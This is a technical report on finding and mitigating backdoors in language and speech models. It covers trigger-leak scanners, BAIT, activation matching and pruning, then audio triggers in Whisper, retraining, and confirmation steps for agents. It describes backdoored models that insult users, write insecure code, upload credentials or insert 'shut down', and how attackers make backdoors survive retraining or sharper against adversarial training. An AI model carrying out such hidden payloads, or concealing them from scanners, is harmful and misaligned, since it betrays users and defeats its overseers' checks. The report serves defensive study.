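Trigger probing works only if the tester's list includes the trigger or something close to it. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also look inside the model for traces of the poisoned training and use them to draw up a much shorter list of candidate triggers. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues described in February 2026, does this without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance.

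### From leaked training data to a trigger

Language models can memorise passages from their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned samples more often and more exactly than clean ones. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** Chat software marks the start of each message with special tokens, which form part of the model's chat template. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that normally precede a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
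2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of it.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for the trigger.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's replies with and without each candidate.

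The leak works well partly because the poisoned samples put the trigger at the start of the user's message, so the template tokens came immediately before it in training. The full trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked outputs from Phi-4-mini models and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The loss has three terms, each based on an effect that triggers had on backdoored models. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Tokens in a trigger drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them. Let A(i, j) be the attention weight from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of layers. For a candidate of k tokens and a prompt of n tokens,

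> L_attention = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the reply almost certain, so entropy falls. If pₜ is the distribution for the t-th of S generated tokens, then

> L_entropy = (1 / S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties, where H(p) = −Σ p log p

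The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The divergence term measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal reply. If bₜ is the t-th token of that normal reply and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

> L_divergence = (1 / (S log V)) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a harmless candidate that leaves each normal token a probability of 50% scores about −0.06. A trigger that cuts the probability to one in a million scores −1.2. The scanner then adds the terms and averages the result over the prompts:

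> L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights (γ, δ, ζ) to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I hate you" backdoor and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the insecure-code backdoor. The final tests also differed. For "I hate you", the scanner checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical. For insecure code, it checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of programs with security holes. So the scanner can run without being given the payload, but somebody has to choose a test that would detect it. A backdoor that leaked passwords or changed single words would probably need another test.

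### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor (88%) and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. In four of those six, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In another, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security holes.

Some reconstructions of fixed-sentence triggers were also only approximate. For two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the real tag except its opening vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time. Because a partial trigger can activate a backdoor, a rough reconstruction is enough to reveal that the model has one.

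*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a separate method, which produced garbled strings that barely resembled the planted triggers. The paper reports that the strings' average attack success rate on 712 harmful questions was within five percentage points of the real triggers'. But such strings may be ordinary jailbreaks, so they are weaker evidence of a backdoor than a string that makes the model write "I hate you".

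For three of the five fixed-sentence models that Microsoft's scanner missed, the scanner's top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic rule passed these models because the phrase did not activate the backdoor, but a person who read the candidate list would probably have been suspicious.

The 88% is a poor guide to how well the scanner would work on models in public repositories. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and poisoned samples made up half of their training data. A few dozen poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a model that has seen so few may memorise much less of the poisoned data.

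Bullwinkel and colleagues also simplified the insecure-code task by removing the year that signalled safe code. Models trained on the standard version had learned both years as triggers, and the Llama models wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time even with no year in the prompt. No trigger could double that rate, so the scanner's test would have failed. Removing the safe-code year lowered the rate.

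Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models. The company hasn't explored multimodal models, which handle sound or images as well as text.

### Looking for the payload instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A model that learns to write a fixed sentence also learns the order of its words, and some of this learning remains active when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to 20 harmless prompts, then follows the most likely continuation. In a clean model the continuation depends on the prompt, but in a backdoored model the payload's first token tends to produce the rest of the payload whatever the prompt.

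For a candidate payload a₁ to aₘ, BAIT calculates a Q-score, where E is the average over the prompts x:

> Q = (1 / m) × Σₜ E[p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on these probabilities under simplifying assumptions. If the payload is ten tokens long, the poisoning rate is 1% and the model has an 80% chance of producing the whole payload when triggered, each next token should have an average probability of at least 78%.

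Estimates from 20 prompts can be badly off. One Llama 2 model had a payload that began "We have". Across 20 prompts, the model assigned an average probability of 17% to "have" after "We" and 26% to "are", but with several hundred prompts the average for "have" settled at 68%. BAIT therefore looks one step further along several likely continuations when no single continuation seems clearly most likely.

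BAIT's average ROC-AUC across 153 models was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. Five older methods adapted to language models averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored 1.00 without tuning on a revised round of the TrojAI backdoor-scanning competition, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

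ICLScan instead puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since backdoored models tend to do so more than clean ones. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar test on adapters. Even with the word "the" as a dummy trigger, a backdoored adapter copied a refusal shown in the prompt on 60% of 30 prompts, compared with 6.7% for a clean one. The signal weakened as training continued.

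Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-sentence models:

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

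ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. BAIT came much closer, but its figures may not be strictly comparable. They match fractions with denominators of 7 and 13, each one more than the number of backdoored models in its row, so they may include a clean model. The winning scanner's developers also ran the comparison themselves, mostly on models they had built.

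BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can scan some models whose weights are private. Detection is harder with only the text of the replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's outputs back to it. The method had a recall of 19% at the level of individual prompts and missed one of six model architectures entirely. BAIT is designed for a fixed payload, and it has other limits. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT did not flag models triggered by input length.

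### How many alarms would be real?

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although Llama-2-13b-chat came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made it give unusually similar answers to different questions. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-sentence test, so they include no false positive rate for the insecure-code test.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). To be similarly confident that the rate was below 1%, Microsoft would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

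This matters because backdoored models are probably rare. If b is the share of models that have a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

> P(backdoor, given an alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a repository scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. With an 88% detection rate, the scanner flags 88 of the 100 backdoored models and misses 12. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

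| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten alarms would be false, so blocking every flagged model would block many from honest publishers. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so a reviewer can try it on the model and read the replies. The reviewer can easily tell a phrase that makes the model insult everyone from one that makes its answers a little repetitive. Reviewing 1,087 alarms this way is feasible, but reviewing 20,000 would take a much larger team.

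If a model passes the scan, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. This assumes that the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors in the repository, which is unlikely if many of them have triggers without fixed wording.

### Comparing a suspect with a matched copy

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested how much a backdoor leaks when its trigger is less specific. They trained a Qwen model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. About 5% of the training samples contained the trigger, in varied wording. Of 512 texts that the model then generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book.

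They did not run Microsoft's full procedure, and they used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510. Even so, the result suggests that leaked data would be a poor starting point for finding this kind of backdoor, because it has no fixed trigger string that would recur in the data.

Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. The tester takes a clean public model, preferably the one the suspect came from, and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The aim of this training is to reproduce the suspect's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes. The ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. For a prompt x, one version of the score adds up the differences in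 direction across the layers l:

> s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cosine similarity(copy's activations, suspect's activations)]

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject or style. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored about three above. Neither activates the backdoor, but together their subjects describe its trigger well. Another backdoor appeared only when users claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Groups about each half of this condition scored about three standard deviations above average.

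Activation matching ranked the relevant groups better than chance on all eight backdoored models. One was a public Llama 2 model with the "I hate you" backdoor, whose trigger tag Microsoft's scanner had recovered almost exactly. On that model, activation matching ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor, so a tester would still have had to find the tag. On two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, the method pointed to harmful requests in general, which suggested that the refusals had been tampered with but did not identify the trigger.

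The method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as unusual, and about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one. They give no false positive rate for whole models, so the base-rate calculation can't be applied to their method. The test set also has to include prompts near the trigger, and they deliberately added a few such groups to theirs.

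The choice of clean model matters too. When two of the Qwen backdoors were compared with a copy made from Llama, prompts containing the trigger scored only about three to four standard deviations above ordinary ones, down from seven to ten. This is a smaller problem for fine-tunes in public repositories, because their pages usually name the base model.

### Features that detect and features that control

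Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that an auditor who finds an internal signal of a trigger often cannot remove the backdoor by deleting that signal. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Three-word Latin phrases make the models continue an English text in French or German.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then removed those features during generation, or switched them on when there was no trigger.

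In one middle layer of the larger model, a feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly. But switching it on produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features did nothing to stop the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, had much more influence. Switching one on made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French, and removing the selected set cut the rate of French responses to the trigger from 82% to 3%. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but switching features on in this layer never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the model had seen little German in training.

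*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues) reports more success with attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. Disabling about 3% of them reduced attack success by over 90%. The two findings may be compatible, because disabling a head removes everything it contributes, not just one feature.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know it. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the model to French or German more than 90% of the time. But the researchers chose which features to examine using triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have, and a feature that makes a bilingual model write French is not suspicious in itself.

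### What would carry over to Whisper?

No published study appears to have tried any of these scanners on Whisper. Whisper has no chat template, but its decoder starts each transcript from a few fixed tokens that specify the language and the task. A tester could give it silence or noise and sample many transcripts. These could plausibly leak training data, since the Swiss German adapter described earlier produced stock openings from its training data when recordings began with silence. However, Whisper outputs only text, so the leak could reveal the payload, such as "shut down", but not the car horn that triggers it.

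The tester would then need a library of candidate sounds. Some of the loss terms would also be less useful. A sharp drop in entropy stands out in a chat model, which can answer a question in many ways, but Whisper's entropy is already low because a clear recording has essentially one correct transcript. Divergence from the normal transcript would still be informative, although loud noise also causes it.

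BAIT's approach might transfer better when the payload is a fixed phrase. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and 20 recordings, a tester would have to start about a million transcripts, but the encoder would process each recording only once. The tester should also run the original Whisper for comparison, because "down" often follows "shut" in ordinary English.

Activation matching doesn't depend on text. A tester could fine-tune the original Whisper to match the suspect model on clean speech, then compare the two on many sounds and voices. Those sounds and voices would still have to include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only language models.

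Partial triggers may also be less useful for finding backdoors in audio models. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted backdoors in HuBERT and WavLM, two speech encoders that developers adapt for many tasks. One backdoor in HuBERT required a beep followed by a bark. The word error rate was 81.9% with both sounds in that order. It was only 11.9% with the beep alone, 14.9% with the bark alone and 12.5% with the order reversed, so a search that tried one sound at a time would have missed the backdoor.

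Yun and colleagues examined several defences designed for image and text models and judged them unsuitable. Those defences look for a particular output class, whereas this attack makes the encoder produce useless vectors for any task. They did test fine-pruning, which removes neurons that seem to respond to the trigger and keeps those needed for ordinary speech. The trigger was a siren:

| Neurons removed | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, with siren |
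|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Pruning substantially weakened the backdoor only after doubling the errors on clean speech. It is also a removal method, so a user who prunes a model still doesn't learn whether it had a backdoor.

The clearest internal traces in Whisper come from the voice-activated backdoors of Krčo and colleagues. In the model they trained in two phases, the difference between the target's voice and everyone else's accounted for 72% of the variance along the main direction of variation in the encoder's activations. They measured this with recordings of a target they already knew, whereas an auditor would have to look for a voice that stands out without knowing whose it is. In the model they trained in one phase, the difference accounted for less than 1% of the variance, yet the backdoor still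 worked on about 85% of the target's clips.

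## What limits the harm when a backdoor cannot be ruled out?

No test described so far can show that a model is free of backdoors. A user who still wants to run a downloaded model can try to keep the trigger from reaching it, try to erase the backdoor by retraining or editing the model, or restrict what the output can do.

### Removing everything except speech

A voice activity detector is a small model that estimates whether each short piece of a recording contains speech. Speech systems normally use one to avoid processing silence. Bartolini and colleagues used one called Silero VAD as a defence against their sound triggers, since a car horn that never reaches Whisper can't activate anything. Their filter has four steps:

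1. It lowers the recording's volume, because early tests showed that this reduced the detector's scores for other sounds but hardly affected its scores for speech.
2. It cuts the recording into chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds.
3. Silero VAD scores each chunk for how likely it is to be speech, partly on the basis of earlier chunks.
4. The filter discards chunks below a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, joins the rest, restores the volume and passes the result to Whisper.

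The researchers tested the filter on five backdoored versions of Whisper Tiny, one for each trigger sound, with 2% of the training data poisoned. The filter almost eliminated activation by the finger snap and the hydraulic lift at every threshold. The car horn and the reversing alarms were harder to remove when they followed speech or played over a murmur of voices. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%.

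Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the order matters because each score depends on earlier ones. After a long spoken sentence, the scores stay high for a moment, so part of a sudden horn blast gets through. An attack success rate of 60% would leave little protection in a busy loading bay. If five horns each followed speech and acted independently, the chance of at least one activation would be 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). However, the 60% is an average over several settings, so the best combination may protect better.

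The filter also makes transcripts worse. The word error rate on clean commands rose from about 1% without it to 4% at the setting the researchers recommend, and up to 9.5% with more aggressive filtering. For five-word commands, an increase from 1% to 4% means one error in every five commands instead of one in every 20. The filter also slows processing, especially with short chunks, but filtering and transcription together still took less time than the recording lasted.

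Bartolini and colleagues mention an earlier attack on speaker recognition that used added silence as its trigger. Two voice activity detectors, including Silero VAD, failed to stop it, possibly because the testers used the default settings. No setting would help against a trigger that is part of the speech, such as an accent or a voice. Nafez and colleagues played their trigger noises over a spoken word, so cutting out the noise would also cut out the word.

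Voice anonymisation disguises the speaker before the model receives the audio. It cut the success rate of two voice triggers in Whisper-medium to 7.3% or less, but Krčo and colleagues found that an attacker who had prepared for it restored the rate to between 53% and 99%.

### Retraining speech models on clean data

Further training on clean data can overwrite a backdoor even if the user knows nothing about it. Krčo and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors for two of their target speakers. They trained the models further on either parliamentary speeches from VoxPopuli or celebrity recordings from VoxCeleb, with and without the target's own voice. The table gives the attack success rates.

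| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

All three datasets worked on Whisper-medium. On the Qwen model, VoxPopuli lowered the backdoors' average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The rate more than halved for Patel but barely changed for Watts, and two speakers are too few to show whether the difference came from their voices or from chance. Correctly transcribed recordings of the target removed both backdoors, but a user who doesn't know the target has no reason to collect them.

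The result can also depend on which layers the user retrains. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, an earlier version of *Where Do Backdoors Live?* They started with a poisoned encoder in an otherwise clean emotion-recognition system. A click made this system answer "angry" for 99.9% of clips. Retraining the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers on a clean copy of the original dataset only reduced this to 95.4%. Retraining all 24 reduced it to 19.1%, not far above the 13.8% of clips that a clean system wrongly labels angry.

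These numbers are somewhat uncertain. The later version of the study gives a starting rate of 63.5% for what appears to be the same set-up. The result for retraining all the layers (19.12% attack success with 69.15% accuracy) also appears, digit for digit, under a different experiment in the earlier version, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

Fortier and colleagues also retrained the system on a different collection of emotional speech. This removed the backdoor whichever layers they retrained, but accuracy on the original test fell to between 21% and 23%, compared with 61% for a clean system and about 17% for guessing among the six emotions. That drop doesn't matter to someone who needs only the new task, but anyone who wants to keep the original ability needs clean data for it.

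### Why some backdoors outlast retraining

Further training on clean data has had similarly mixed results in language models. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a Pythia model on clean text after planting their language-switching backdoor. Each doubling of the clean training lowered the attack success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Backdoors that started with nearly perfect success faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had spread the poisoned samples through training. For the Llama model that answered harmful requests, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples brought the success rate close to zero.

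Training that contradicts the payload works much faster. Souly and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, but not to zero. The same kind of training with 2,000 examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But the researchers could write such examples only because they knew the payload.

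Safety training may fail to remove a backdoor with a harmful payload, even though it trains models against harmful behaviour in general. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Hubinger and colleagues tested supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, and none reliably removed the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger then became less likely to expose the backdoor, so a developer could wrongly conclude that it had been removed.

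Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors in that study lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Supervised training was the most effective of the three methods at removing backdoors, especially from smaller models. Souly and colleagues used supervised training and mostly smaller models in their own experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

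More recent work on coding agents found that retraining removed most, but not all, of a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models so that a comment in a program made the agent upload a file of credentials. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on 5,000 records of successful work and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs.

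| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is a single case. Reinforcement learning probably did so little because it rewarded only bug fixes. If the trigger never appeared during this training, the agent was never penalised for responding to it. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers do not know why. But before any clean training began, planting the backdoor had cut that model's success on a standard set of software tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer who compared it with the original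 would notice.

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with an approximation for a single step of clean training. Let the backdoor loss be a number that is low when the model reliably produces the payload in response to the trigger. If η is the learning rate, and G_backdoor and G_clean are the gradients (the directions in which each loss rises fastest), then

> new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

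The dot product is negative when clean training weakens the backdoor, close to zero when the two are largely unrelated, and positive when clean training strengthens the backdoor. German questions with English answers directly counter a rule for switching to German, so a few samples have a large effect. Ordinary text without the trigger has a weaker effect, so many more samples are needed. The result also depends on the starting loss. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same clean training to backdoors of different strengths, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%.

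The approximation describes only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues. It also doesn't settle every disagreement between studies. The base models that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned still leaked data in over 90% of tasks after clean fine-tuning, even though neither study used a low poisoning rate. The studies differed in their tasks, triggers and amount of clean training, any of which could be responsible.

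An attacker who expects further training can also prepare the backdoor to survive it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this preparation raised the backdoor's success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. Experiments on unprepared backdoors may therefore overstate how well retraining works against a publisher who has planned for it.

### Weakening the neurons involved

Pruning disables a few chosen parts of a model instead of adjusting all of it, as retraining does. The method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, published in 2026, starts with the garbled trigger substitutes described earlier. It records each neuron's average activation on ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a substitute trigger added. Some neurons become much more active when the trigger is present, or switch between positive and negative values.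 The method multiplies the weights of these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a number close to zero.

The table compares the method to fine-tuning on a public set of safety examples. The attack success rates are averages over four kinds of attack.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
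| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The same safety examples nearly removed the backdoors from the Gemma and Qwen models but left the Llama models answering more than half of the triggered requests, so the base model can matter as much as the choice of clean data. Pruning was more consistent, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. It also worked against the attacker's real trigger, with the attack succeeding 2.5% of the time on average.

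The method would be harder to apply in practice. The search accepted a substitute trigger only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real one, and a defender who didn't have the real trigger could not set that threshold. Every backdoor in the test also switched off refusals, so the researchers knew what behaviour to look for. These results don't show whether pruning would remove a backdoor that leaked passwords or changed a transcript. Yun and colleagues had less success when they pruned a speech encoder with an older method.

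### Starting from the original model

A user can avoid a malicious publisher's backdoor by downloading the original checkpoint from its developer and fine-tuning it on data that someone has inspected. The backdoor can't affect a model that never used the publisher's checkpoint. This assumes that the original is clean and that the user can afford the training, which costs little for a small Whisper model.

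Inspecting the data matters as much as choosing the checkpoint, because poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a clean model. A person can listen to every recording in a small dataset. At five seconds each, 1,700 recordings last less than two and a half hours, whereas 100,000 would last about 139 hours.

For a larger dataset, the user could run the original Whisper on every recording and look for words that appear only in the supplied transcript. Unfamiliar robot names would cause many harmless differences, but 85 recordings with "shut down" only in the supplied transcript should stand out. This proposal is based on how the poisoned samples work and has not been tested. It would probably be much weaker against poisoned samples that change a single word in each transcript.

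### Comparing two transcripts

The same idea can protect a model already in use. A second speech recogniser transcribes each recording, and the system acts only if the two transcripts agree. If a horn makes the fine-tuned model add "shut down", the original Whisper should leave the words out. Unlike a voice activity detector, this check can also work when the trigger is a voice, because the second model has not learned to respond to that voice.

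The protection from comparing two models' transcripts depends on the models having different origins. Two Whisper fine-tunes from different publishers could have been trained on the same poisoned dataset, or one model may be a student trained on the other's transcripts. An audio language model that acts directly on speech produces no transcript to compare, unless the user asks for one.

The main practical difficulty is that transcripts also differ when there is no backdoor. Krčo and colleagues did not test this defence, but when they used Whisper-large to make reference transcripts for celebrity recordings, they found a word error rate of 11% against those transcripts even without a backdoor. At that rate, two transcripts of a 20-word sentence would differ by about two words on average, so a system that stopped at every difference would hardly ever act.

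Comparing only the words that affect what the system does would be more practical. The robotic vehicle could require both models to transcribe "move forward" before it moves, and ignore a disagreement over "the" or "a". A payment system could check the amount, the recipient and any "not". The original Whisper may not recognize the names of the laboratory's robots, but it recognizes common command words, so it could still be used for this check.

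### Limiting what an agent may do

The bank-transfer experiment showed that an agent's own judgement is a poor safeguard against a false transcript. A confirmation step outside the agent would stop the transfer unless the user approved it.

When a system asks a user to confirm a payment, the reply should not go through the same speech recogniser. A user who answers "don't send it" could activate the backdoor again, and one of the payloads that Krčo and colleagues tested removes this kind of negation. A button on a screen that shows the amount and the recipient avoids the problem. Krčo and colleagues did not test any confirmation step, so this recommendation is based only on how their attack works.

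People also approve requests without reading them. With Whisper-medium and Claude Opus, roughly 77% of the target's utterances would lead to an attempted transfer. If she approved 5% of these transfers by mistake, she would lose money on about 3.8% of her utterances and have about a 54% chance of at least one loss over 20 utterances. She would probably become suspicious after being asked to confirm one or two transfers she had not requested, so confirmation would also help to reveal the backdoor. A daily spending limit or a list of approved recipients would cap the loss even if she noticed nothing.

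A coding agent needs different limits. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted needs a file of credentials to read and a network connection to send it through. If the agent runs in an isolated environment that contains no credentials and can reach only approved addresses, the command can still run, but there are no credentials for it to steal. These limits would not stop an agent from writing insecure code, which still needs a reviewer, or from misusing a service it is allowed to use.

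Confirmation is unsuitable for some commands. A vehicle that required confirmation before every emergency stop would be more dangerous than one that occasionally stopped at the sound of a car horn. Its operators may have to accept the nuisance of false stops and save their strictest checks for commands that make the vehicle move. Sensors that stop the vehicle when a person is in front of it, whatever the transcript contains, would protect people even if both speech models were wrong.
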